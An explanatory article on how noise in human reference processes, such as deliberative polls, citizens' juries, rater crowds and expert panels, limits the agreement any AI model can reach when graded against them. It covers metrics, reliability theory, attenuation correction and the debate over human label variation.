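# Measuring the noise ceiling of human reference processes used to grade AI behaviour

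## Grading AI against a human process

Researchers sometimes grade an AI system by how closely it agrees with a human procedure, called the *reference process*. For example, they ask a language model the questions from a public poll, or have it judge texts that paid raters have already judged, and then compare the two sets of results. The human result serves as the answer key, but a second poll of different people, or a second panel of equally good experts, would give a somewhat different one. Even a perfect model could not reliably match the part of a result that is due to chance. The *noise ceiling* is the highest expected agreement that any model could reach given this variation.

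Suppose a poll puts 100 yes-or-no policy questions to a few hundred people, and a model picks the majority's side on 70 of them. The organisers held the poll only once, so nobody knows how often a second poll would have matched the first. If the two polls would have agreed on 75 questions, the model's score of 70% is almost as good as a second poll's, but if they would have agreed on 95, it is 25 points lower.

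### Why developers use a process

Arithmetic can be graded without polling people, but many questions about how an AI system should behave have no answer key. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about political discussion: when several AI agents debate a problem with a checkable answer, their agreement is some evidence that they are right, but that reasoning does not carry over to a policy dispute.

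If developers write the answers themselves, the standard is only their own opinion. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which describes training a model on principles gathered from the public, starts from the finding that the values language models express tend to reflect a limited part of society. Using a procedure to set the standard can avoid this problem, because people who disagree about the right answer may still accept the same way of reaching one. This is the reasoning behind *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which grades AI against deliberative polls.

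Medicine began using human judgment as a reference earlier, and for a different reason. In *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001) explain that doctors often have to make decisions without a clinical trial that covers their particular patient. Researchers therefore combine the available evidence with the judgment of a panel. Fitch and colleagues also warn that a panel is likely to be less reliable where the evidence is thin. This is a problem for grading, because thin evidence is the usual reason for convening a panel.

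### Deliberative polls and citizens' juries

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. The complaint behind it was that ordinary polls mostly record what people say about questions they have barely considered. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, set out the design:

1. Pollsters interview a random sample of the population and invite the same people to an event.
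2. Those who accept receive briefing materials with the main arguments on each side. An advisory board of interested parties typically checks these for balance.
3. At the event, usually a weekend, organisers assign participants at random to small discussion groups, each with a trained moderator.
4. The groups draft questions, and panels of experts and policymakers answer them in front of everyone.
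5. Participants answer the original questions again.

Many deliberative polls add a control group that does not deliberate, to separate the effect of the weekend event from the effect of that week's news. Most events have had between about 130 and 450 participants, according to *Deliberative Polling®* (2009), an entry in Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation.

The output of a deliberative poll is a share or a mean opinion on each question after deliberation, or the shift from before to after. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports that in a 2011 poll in South Korea, the share saying the country should possess nuclear weapons fell 19 points, from 53% to 34%. In the 2017 poll on whether to resume building two South Korean reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, support for resuming rose only from 57.0% to 59.2% of those who took a side. A researcher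 can grade a model on the final level or on the shift, and a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

A citizens' jury is smaller and runs longer. The Jefferson Center's *Components of a Citizens Jury* recommends 15 to 24 people, drawn at random and balanced to resemble their community in traits such as age, education, race and politics. The jurors hear and question expert presenters, some neutral and some arguing for a position, and deliberate with a moderator for three to six days. The format varies a good deal. A planning guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, suggests 8 to 12 people. Juries usually end with recommendations that the jurors write themselves. *What is a Citizens' Jury?*, by the Australian foundation newDemocracy, asks for an 80% majority when a jury votes, but reports that juries seldom need to vote. Written recommendations make juries harder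 to use for grading, because somebody must first turn them into a yes, a no or a number.

### Crowds of raters

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which a chatbot's ideal behaviour is a matter of opinion. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choice. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The post doesn't report how well a second group of 1,000 people would have agreed with the first, so there is no human baseline to compare with the 80%.

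Individual judgments can be combined into a crowd's verdict by majority vote, by averaging ratings, or by merging rankings. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) merged rankings by averaging each response's position across raters and ordering the responses by that average. They also scored responses against criteria that the crowd had written, and checked how well those scores predicted people's preferences. Between two responses, an individual rater preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The same scores matched the order in the crowd's merged ranking for about 75% of pairs. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to one rater, so a model will tend to look better when graded against a merged verdict than against individuals.

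### Expert panels

The RAND/UCLA method, described in Fitch and colleagues' manual, is an elaborate example. Researchers first review the medical literature and list patient scenarios for an operation, from about 200 to over 3,000. Panel members rate each scenario at home on a scale from 1 (the expected harms of the operation greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the reverse). They then meet for a day or two under a moderator, where each member sees their own ratings beside everyone else's. The panel discusses the disagreements, with no pressure to agree, and each member rates every scenario again.

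The median of the final ratings determines the category: 1–3 is inappropriate, 4–6 uncertain and 7–9 appropriate. If the panel is badly split, the scenario counts as uncertain whatever the median. These cut-offs can magnify small differences. Suppose nine members give 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7, so the operation is appropriate. If two of the members who chose 7 had chosen 6, it would be uncertain.

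Experts who grade AI usually follow a lighter procedure. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians separately judged whether a model's responses met each item on a checklist. The researchers compared each physician's judgments with the verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician decided where those two disagreed. In a larger exercise, described in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to people in distress. Experts agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. These figures are for individual experts, and two whole panels might well agree more often.

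### Mean, variance and standard error

Five raters give a response 4, 6, 6, 7 and 7 out of 10, so the mean is 6. The *variance* measures how widely the ratings spread around the mean. It is the sum of their squared distances from the mean (4 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 6) divided by one less than the number of ratings (4), which gives 1.5.

The *standard error* is how far the mean would typically fall from the population's true mean because of who happened to be asked. It is the square root of the variance divided by the number of raters, so quadrupling the number of raters halves it. With a variance of 1.5 and five raters, it is √(1.5 / 5), or about 0.55. If 60% of 200 randomly chosen people say yes, the standard error of that share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and a range of two standard errors either way runs from 53% to 67%.

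Fishkin and Luskin insist on random sampling partly because it makes this calculation possible. The standard error covers only sampling error, the variation in results due to chance in who is selected. It doesn't include the effect that a different moderator or briefing booklet might have had.

### Turning two results into a score

Jang and colleagues had the model GPT-6-sol answer eight two-sided policy questions in the role of 640 fictional Koreans, and compared the share choosing the first option with the share in two national surveys. The surveys involved no deliberation, but the scoring works the same way.

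| First option, against its rival | Model | Survey | Gap (points) | Same majority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 90% | 68% | 22 | Yes |
| Penalties before voluntary effort | 43% | 54% | 11 | No |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 97% | 70% | 27 | Yes |
| Renewables before recycling technology | 12% | 51% | 39 | No |
| Flexible work before higher parental-leave pay | 100% | 61% | 39 | Yes |
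| More childcare before better curriculum | 79% | 58% | 21 | Yes |
| Tax benefits before cash support | 11% | 56% | 45 | No |
| Easier home loans before housing reserved for newlyweds | 98% | 53% | 45 | Yes |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of questions on which the majorities match, here five of eight, or 62.5%. It is easy to understand but rather sensitive to sampling error. On renewables, the survey's majority was 51%. With about 3,000 respondents, the standard error is at least 0.9 points, so another survey could easily have found the opposite majority, which would have raised the same model's score to 75%.

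Results from *SNEAK* (2026), a test of how well models communicate without leaking information, hint at how much close calls affect agreement scores. In one task, its automated evaluators matched the most popular choice of five human annotators on 66.7% of all items and on 74.2% of items with a clear human majority.

Percentage agreement also includes matches that would happen by luck. *Kappa* takes these out:

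kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two parties' rates of answering yes plus the product of their rates of answering no. If the model and the poll in the opening example each answered yes to half the questions, chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and 70% agreement gives a kappa of (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, two physicians grading AI answers agreed on 75.6% of items with a kappa of 0.512, which implies that chance agreement was also about 50%.

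One pair of raters can have a higher percentage agreement than another but a much lower kappa. If two raters each approve 90% of answers, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.81 + 0.01), so observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

*Correlation* measures whether the model's numbers tend to be high on the same questions as the poll's. The numerator is the sum, over all questions, of the model's difference from its own mean times the poll's difference from its own mean. The denominator is the square root of the model's summed squared differences times the poll's summed squared differences. The result lies between −1 and 1, where 0 means no linear relation. The eight pairs in the table have a correlation of 0.60.

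Correlation ignores differences of scale. If a poll shifts opinion by +10, +5, 0 and −5 points on four questions and conversations with a model shift it by +4, +2, 0 and −2, the correlation is 1, though the model's effect is only 40% as large.

*Distance* takes the size of the errors into account. The average gap in the table is 31 points. When a question has more than two options, one common measure adds up the gaps over all the options and halves the total. If a poll splits 50/30/20 and a model 60/30/10, the distance is 10 points, which is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the poll to match the model. Lower is better, so noise in the poll sets a floor on distance, whereas it sets a ceiling on agreement.

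So the same eight answers earn 62.5%, 0.60 or 31 points. None of these converts into the others, and each has its own limit.

### Runs, replications and the ceiling

A *run* is one complete use of a reference process, with its own participants and date. The 2017 Shin-Kori poll was one run. A *replication* is another run of the same process on the same questions, meant to be equivalent to the first. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, comes close to having a replication. Two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, graded the same AI responses, which yields 82,500 pairs of decisions to compare. The larger group was mostly residents and the smaller was mostly attending physicians, who are more senior, so differences between the groups may reflect seniority as well as chance.

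*SCRIBE* (2026), which compares a model's ratings of word meanings with people's, defines its noise ceiling as the expected correlation between a noise-free model and the average of a given number of raters. This ceiling is easy to confuse with the performance of a typical human, which can be far lower. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses 80 people's fluency ratings of 140 speech samples from language learners. A single rater's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the group average, while a perfect model could have reached about 0.99. A model that scored 0.70 would therefore beat the typical rater but remain well below the noise ceiling.

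The ceiling is somewhat higher than the agreement between a run and its replication, because the replication has random error of its own and an ideal model has none. If a second poll in the opening example matched the first on 75 questions, the ceiling would be somewhat above 75%.

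## Noise, disagreement, bias and change

*Noise* is variation between runs that ought to be equivalent. If two panels of the same kind, convened in the same way, rate the same AI answer 4 and 7 out of 10, the three-point gap is noise, whichever rating is better. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in *Noise* (2021). In one of their examples, underwriters at an insurance company separately set premiums for the same five fictional customers. The premiums typically differed by 55%, about five times as much as most of the underwriters and executives had expected. Nobody needed to know the correct premium to measure this difference. This is useful for grading AI on moral and political questions, because researchers can measure the noise in a reference process without an answer key.

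Someone has to decide which runs should be equivalent. Polls in Seoul and Toronto will give different results, but people would call the difference noise only if they thought the country shouldn't matter.

### Three things that are not noise

*Disagreement* is variation between people within one run. If 70 of 100 raters approve of an answer in one run and 70 of 100 approve in the next, the raters disagree in both runs, but there is no noise in the approval share. But a process that records only part of the disagreement can turn it into noise. If each run uses one randomly chosen rater per answer, and 70% of raters would approve of an answer, two runs will give opposite verdicts on it 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

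*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports experiments on BeaverTails, a collection of AI answers with safety labels. Pairs of language models labelling the answers disagreed on 10–20% of them. The paper estimates from this that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if the dataset's creators hired different people. The true number may be higher, since earlier studies found that people disagree more than models do on safety tasks.

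*Bias* here means an error that every run repeats, so comparing runs can't reveal it. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) describes a case from medical texts, where raters marked which relation a sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence mentioned only that a physician had been the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts marked it as expressing a causal relation, because they knew that one causes the other. Lay raters read more literally and marked no relation. A second panel of experts would probably have made the same mistake and so agreed with the first.

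Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that agreement is evidence of reliability (whether a measurement can be repeated), not of validity (whether it is correct). When raters are biased by a shared misreading of a question, a model that has picked up that misreading will score higher than one that interpreted the question correctly.

Where a true value exists, bias and noise combine in a simple way:

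average squared error = bias² + variance due to noise

Suppose the true value is 60, and runs average 66 with a standard deviation of 4. The average squared error is 6² + 4² = 52. Averaging a great many runs would remove the 16 that comes from noise, but the 36 from bias would remain.

*Real change* is a shift in opinion or circumstances between runs. Aroyo and Welty imagine raters picking out mentions of terrorists in old news. They suggest that raters in the 1990s would have labelled Osama bin Laden a hero in a sentence about his support for fighters against the Soviet Union, and that raters after 2001 would have labelled him a terrorist. Neither label would be a random error. The difference between two runs held years apart mixes this kind of change with noise, and a researcher with only those two runs can't separate them. Holding two runs at each date would help. If runs in the same month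 typically differ by 3 points and runs two years apart differ by 15, most of the 15 is probably change.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three components. The invented ratings below show how each might appear when people rate three AI answers out of 10.

| Rater | Advice on medication | Summary of a political dispute | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|
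| Ana | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Chloe | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Ana, two weeks later | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Ben gives every answer two points less than Ana does. This is *level noise*, a difference in overall strictness. Chloe's average is the same as Ana's, but she is warier of a chatbot's medical advice and fonder of its jokes. This is *pattern noise*, a difference in how raters respond to particular cases. Ana's own ratings also change a little when she grades the same answers again, perhaps because she is tired or has just read something much worse. This is *occasion noise*.

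How much differences between raters distort the score depends on how researchers compute it. The correlation between Ana's and Ben's ratings is 1, because correlation ignores a uniform shift. But if an answer needs a rating of at least 5 to pass, Ana passes two answers and Ben passes one. The correlation between Ana's and Chloe's ratings is −0.85, even though their averages are equal.

Kahneman and his co-authors think that pattern noise is usually larger than level noise and that occasion noise is often small. They call this picture tentative and expect exceptions, such as asylum decisions, where they think level noise dominates.

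Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, developed a statistical model with similar parts. In their model, the label that rater *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* depends on:

- μ_j + δ_ij, the meaning that most people see in the item plus this rater's own stable interpretation of it
- β_j, how difficult or ambiguous the item is for everybody
- ρ_i, the rater's stable tendencies, such as strictness
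- σ_ijt, passing influences such as fatigue or distraction

ρ corresponds roughly to level noise, δ to pattern noise and σ to occasion noise. Unlike pattern noise, however, Chew and colleagues' δ doesn't count as error, because they treat it as part of what the rater sincerely believes to be the right answer.

The components described so far for individual raters also apply to whole runs. A panel of doctors may be stricter than other panels about every operation, or only about back surgery because its one back surgeon is cautious, and it may change its ratings if it meets again. Ben's strictness hardly matters in a run with 200 independent raters, but the effect of a briefing booklet that they all read averages out only over more runs with other booklets, not over more raters.

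### Hard cases

If a population is split exactly 50/50 on whether a chatbot should refuse a certain request, disagreement is at its maximum, but the measured share has almost no noise in large runs. Every large run will find a share near 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 points for 1,000 randomly chosen people. However, two runs will find the same majority only about half the time. Polling more people doesn't help, because the share gets closer to 50% but remains equally likely to fall on either side.

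Larger runs help if the split is a little less even. Suppose 55% of the population favour refusal. A run of 200 people will show the correct majority about 92% of the time, and two such runs will agree about 86% of the time. With 1,000 people, both figures are above 99%. The amount of noise in a process on a given question can therefore depend heavily on whether researchers record the majority verdict or the share of people who favour refusal.

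Suppose two citizens' juries hear different experts and reach opposite recommendations. If the organisers chose the experts from the same pool by the same rules, the choice varies by chance from run to run and its effect is noise. If one organiser invited only industry experts and the other only campaigners, the juries were different processes and there was no reason to expect them to agree.

The organisers could instead have both juries hear the same experts. The juries would probably agree more often, but the choice of experts would still influence them, as a bias they share. The same happens with anything researchers hold fixed across runs, so a process can look more reliable simply because its organisers never varied the things that affect its results.

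*Whose Gold?* (2026) compared AI judges with several populations of raters separately and found large disagreement between the populations on individual items. A company that always hires raters from one population will never see this disagreement in its own repeated runs. Whether the disagreement should count as noise depends on whether the company wanted the opinion of that population or of people in general.

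A woman might answer a moral dilemma one way and then the other way two weeks later. She may have been in a different mood, which would be occasion noise, or she may have thought about it and changed her mind, which would be real change. Two answers can't show which happened, but a third would help. She should repeat the new answer if she has changed her mind, but will often go back to the old one if she is wavering.

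A participant's inconsistency may not affect the result of the run. If 15 of 100 participants switch from yes to no and another 15 switch from no to yes, 30 people have changed their answers but the share answering yes stays the same.

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, note that people's judgments are rarely consistent over time, although researchers who use human labels usually assume they are. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends measuring how well raters agree with themselves, to check whether disagreements between raters are stable. Its systematic review found that researchers rarely report self-agreement.

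Inconsistency over time can also be systematic. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven narrative functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The labels agreed poorly between readings (kappa 0.17 to 0.29), while the segments' starting points agreed much better (0.47 to 0.73). In two of the myths, the expert went through much the same functions each time but tended to start them one step earlier or later. The study had a single reader, who had also invented the categories, so it can't show how large occasion noise usually is. But it does suggest that some of what looks like occasion noise comes from blurred boundaries between categories.

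### Choosing the quantity to estimate

The hard cases all depend on which quantity the researchers want to estimate. A panel's result can estimate at least three, and the amount of noise in it depends on which one they choose.

| Quantity | Noise | Bias | What further runs would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| This panel's verdict | None | None | Nothing, since the verdict is already known |
| The average verdict of all such panels | The gap between this panel and the average | None, if the panels are a fair sample | Reduce the noise |
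| What people would think under ideal conditions | The gap between this panel and the average | The gap between the average and the ideal | Reduce the noise but leave the bias |

Sometimes the verdict of one panel is what matters. If a company has promised to follow the recommendations of a particular citizens' jury, an AI system that applies them is correct by definition, even if another jury might have recommended something else. A model that has to predict the verdict without seeing it has a harder task, because it can't foresee the chance factors that influence that particular jury.

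More often, developers choose a reference process because they respect that kind of process in general. They use a deliberative poll to learn what informed citizens think, and the 300 people who happened to attend are a means to that end. The natural quantity to measure is then the average over all such polls, and a single poll is a noisy estimate of it.

Some developers may want more than this. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, define a person's *full-consideration attitude* as the one that person would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection. They treat it as the attitude that best fits the person's values and interests. They place attitudes on a scale from 0 (complete opposition to a policy) to 1 (complete support) and define the *appropriateness* of an attitude as:

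appropriateness = 1 − |actual attitude − full-consideration attitude|

Someone who supports a policy at 0.7 but would support it at 0.5 after full consideration has an attitude with an appropriateness of 0.8. Luskin and colleagues write that the fully considered level of support is never known and that even estimating it can be tricky. They use it to make clear what deliberation is supposed to achieve.

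They distinguish two ways a discussion can change people's minds. Participants may weigh the arguments, which should bring them closer to their full-consideration attitudes, or they may respond to social pressure, which may well take them further away. For example, a group might drift towards the opinions of its richer and better-educated members. If every group does this, the drift is a bias that further runs will not reveal. If only some groups do it, it also adds noise.

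Luskin and colleagues looked for such effects in 21 deliberative polls, with 2,601 group-issue pairs. They found no strong or regular drift towards the opinions of advantaged members, towards more extreme positions or towards uniformity within groups. This is reassuring about those three distortions, but it can't show how close deliberative polls come to full consideration, because other distortions are possible, such as a slanted briefing that every group reads.

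A noise ceiling estimated from repeated runs therefore concerns the average verdict of those runs. It does not measure how far that average is from the ideal, which matters a good deal when somebody wants to describe a high score as alignment.

### The dispute over label variation

Researchers who build datasets for AI have argued for years about whether pattern noise is really noise when raters assign *labels* (categories such as "safe" and "unsafe") to items. Many treat differences between raters as errors and average them out, usually by keeping only the majority label. Others think the differences are informative and want to keep them. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, coined the term *human label variation* for plausible differences, such as two defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. The term excludes errors such as slips of attention.

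The best argument for averaging is that raters' independent mistakes tend to cancel. If each rater is right 80% of the time, the majority of three raters is right 90% of the time, the majority of five 94% and the majority of nine 98%. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which the error rate falls exponentially with the number of raters. There is practical evidence too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models generally agreed more closely with the majority of three human coders than with the individual coders. The average gain was 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa.

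The calculation assumes there is a right answer. A majority vote removes minority opinions as effectively as it removes mistakes, and the gain of 0.08 would be the same whichever it removed.

Aroyo and Welty add that disagreement is useful information about the item. They gave raters one sentence stating that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, and everyone agreed it said that antibiotics treat typhus. The raters disagreed about another sentence, which described the use of DDT in the Second World War to control the insects that carry typhus, at a time when antibiotics were in short supply. A careful reader can infer from it that antibiotics treat typhus, but it doesn't quite say so. A dataset that records only the majority label presents the two sentences as equally clear.

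They also object to writing more detailed instructions, the usual remedy for disagreement. In their experience this raises agreement without raising quality, because it forces raters into choices they may not believe in. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a story about UCLA researchers who classified television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to get their coders to agree, and ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

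Disagreement that persists as the crowd grows proves little by itself, because mistakes persist too. If every rater has a 20% chance of misreading an item, a crowd of 1,000 will produce about 200 mistaken labels, just as dependably as it would contain 200 sincere dissenters. Supporters of label variation often point to this persistence. Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of labels settled at 15 to 20 raters per sentence and stayed much the same up to 50, and *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding of persistent disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another.

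Better evidence comes from asking the raters again. In a dataset called VariErr, four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, explained their choices, and two months later judged everybody's labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Chew and colleagues analysed the results. On ambiguous items, raters had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, but only about two-thirds of the odds of later rejecting their own label. In other words, people who departed from the consensus on these items tended to stand by their choice. (The ninefold figure is partly circular, since the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels.)

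The same four raters also had distinct habits. According to *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), the kappa between any two of them was only 0.31 to 0.41, and one of them chose "neutral" more often than the rest. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretation explains these data better than random error around a single truth. They add that two raters may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same training examples, so a stable pattern doesn't prove that each interpretation is valid.

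The dispute has become more pressing now that developers train and test AI systems on people's preferences between answers. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, report an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, with pure error accounting for fewer than a quarter of those. They go further than earlier writers by arguing that preserving variation is an end in itself, because it reflects the plurality of human values. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) likewise see the search for a single correct label as a "consensus trap". *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) suggests that training on averaged judgments of harm also creates a safety risk, by making models overconfident on the most contested cases. Its evidence comes from one dataset and one family of models.

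Defenders of averaging can fairly reply that some of this variation is error. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) notes that raters sometimes misinterpret the text. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* acknowledges that with three raters per post, a 2–1 split could mean a difference in values or one person misreading the post. Plank lists telling errors from real variation as an unsolved problem. Even Aroyo and Welty discard raters who consistently disagree with the crowd and generally don't agree with anyone else.

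They can also point out that somebody often has to decide, as when a chatbot must either answer a request or refuse it. Xu and colleagues accept this and suggest following the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions beside it.

Some recent methods try to remove the errors and keep the opinions. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model in which each rater either gives the answer that their social group considers right or responds carelessly. The model estimates how careful each rater is and what each group's answer is. The researchers tested it on simulated data with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group. As the two groups disagreed on more items, older methods increasingly got the minority's answers wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. This test favoured NUTMEG because the simulated raters behaved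 just as the model assumes. Real groups also disagree among themselves, and the model would still treat a lone dissenter as careless.

How much of this matters depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes *descriptive* labelling, which surveys what raters believe, from *prescriptive* labelling, which asks raters to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. When a company asks raters to apply its written safety policy, a rater who uses a personal standard instead has made an error, but the same answer would be what the company wanted if it had asked what raters personally find offensive.

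For a noise ceiling, variation counts as noise only if it doesn't recur when the process is run again. If 30% of the crowd dissent every time, that 30% is part of the result and a model can learn to predict it, whether the dissenters have different values or have all misread the question. Repeated runs can therefore identify noise, but they can't show whether consistent dissent reflects opinion or error.

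The scoring method determines whether a model gets any credit for predicting the dissent. Plank recommends comparing the model's output with the full distribution of human labels as well as with the most common label. On the question that splits a population 50/50, a model that predicts an even split would score almost perfectly against the full distribution. If the score counts only matches with the majority label, no model can expect to be right more than half the time.

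## How reliability limits agreement

If two deliberative polls on the same questions correlate at 0.64, a perfect model can reach a correlation of 0.80 with either of them. The calculation comes from classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early 20th century to deal with errors in test scores.

### Stable results and noise

Classical test theory treats the result on each question as a sum:

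observed result = stable result + noise

The stable result is the average that the question would receive over a very large number of runs. The noise is the difference between one run's result and that average. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, notes that these definitions guarantee that the noise is uncorrelated with the stable results. The theory also requires the noise in one run to be independent of the noise in another. Traub calls this a crucial assumption, and it can be false.

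Suppose a poll asks about many policies, and the share in favour has a variance of 100 across the questions. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is then 10 points. If 64 of the 100 comes from stable differences between the policies and 36 comes from noise, the reliability is:

r = stable variance / total variance = 64 / 100 = 0.64

The next step uses the *covariance* of two sets of results, which is the average product of their differences from their own means. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

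Two runs share only the stable results, so their covariance is the stable variance, 64. Each run has a standard deviation of 10, so the correlation is 64 / (10 × 10) = 0.64. The expected correlation between two runs therefore equals the reliability, r, so researchers can estimate r by repeating a run.

A perfect model predicts the stable result for every question. Its covariance with a run is also 64, but its predictions have a standard deviation of only 8, because they contain no noise. The correlation is 64 / (8 × 10) = 0.80, which is the square root of 0.64. The same steps give a correlation of √r for any reliability r. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) gives this proof for programs that mark essays.

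If a model has no information about the noise in a particular run, its expected correlation with that run is *c* × √r, where *c* is the correlation between its predictions and the stable results. Because *c* cannot be more than 1, the ceiling on the expected correlation is √r. A model can still beat this ceiling by luck, especially when there are few questions.

Some researchers report the share of variance a model explains, which is the square of the correlation. On that scale the ceiling is r itself, so the perfect model in the example explains 64% of the variance in a run.

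### Correcting for attenuation

Models can be noisy too. A language model may give different answers when somebody asks it the same question twice. With noise on both sides, the limit is:

highest expected correlation = √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the model's answers and r₂ is the reliability of the human run. If the model's answers have a reliability of 0.81, the limit in the running example falls from 0.80 to √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. Researchers can usually remove most of this loss by asking the model each question many times and averaging the answers, which is much less expensive than repeating a deliberative poll.

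Noise lowering a correlation in this way is called *attenuation*. To correct for it, researchers divide the observed correlation by √(r₁ × r₂). If a noise-free model correlates at 0.60 with a run whose reliability is 0.64, the corrected value is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. This estimates the model's correlation with the average of many runs. The square of 0.75 is 0.56, so the model misses about 44% of the stable variance, and noise in the poll can't explain that gap.

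The psychologist Charles Spearman published the correction in 1904. As Traub recounts, Spearman had noticed that repeated measurements of a person's mental ability vary at random, and reasoned that this variation must lower any correlation calculated from them. The statistician Karl Pearson had reported that brothers resemble each other equally in physical and mental traits, with a correlation of about 0.5 for both. Spearman's correction raised the figure for mental ability to 0.8.

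Pearson replied angrily that the formula was "clearly wrong", since it sometimes gave correlations greater than 1. Spearman had also cited two observers whose measurements of the same thing correlated at only 0.22, and Pearson suggested that the observers must have been incompetent. Spearman published a proof in 1907. A later proof, which Spearman and the psychologist William Brown both credited to the statistician Udny Yule, stressed that the errors have to be independent.

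Other critics said investigators should measure things well enough to need no correction. Spearman asked how investigators would know, without the formula, that they had done so.

In 1916 Truman Kelley asked how well the marks in a forty-word spelling test would correlate with pupils' true spelling ability. His answer was √r, which later writers called the *index of reliability*, an older name for the noise ceiling.

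Asking more questions doesn't raise this ceiling. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, points out that more observations do not remove the gap between the observed and true correlations. A poll with 1,000 questions would estimate the model's correlation more precisely than a poll with 50, but a perfect model would still reach only 0.80. To raise the ceiling, researchers have to reduce the noise in each answer.

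### Averaging several runs

One way to reduce the noise is to average the results of several runs. If the noise is independent, averaging *k* runs divides its variance by *k* and leaves the stable variance alone. With two runs in the example, the noise variance falls from 36 to 18 and the reliability rises to 64 / (64 + 18) = 0.78. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same answer from r alone:

reliability of the average of *k* runs = *k*r / (1 + (*k* − 1)r)

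| Runs averaged | Reliability | Ceiling for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The second run raises the ceiling by 0.08, while the last four together raise it by only 0.03. If the organisers can do only a few runs, they will get most of the benefit from the second run.

Spearman and Brown separately published the formula in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a longer test would be. It works just as well for runs or raters, provided that they are equally reliable and their errors are independent.

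The speaking study described earlier, with about 80 raters, shows how much averaging can raise reliability. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* reports a reliability of only 0.37 for a single rater's scores. With *k* = 80, the formula gives 0.98 for the average, which matches the paper's figure.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

When runs produce verdicts rather than numbers, researchers can count agreements directly. Suppose each run has a 0.8 probability of approving a chatbot answer. Two runs both approve it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree 68% of the time. A model that always approves the answer agrees with a run 80% of the time.

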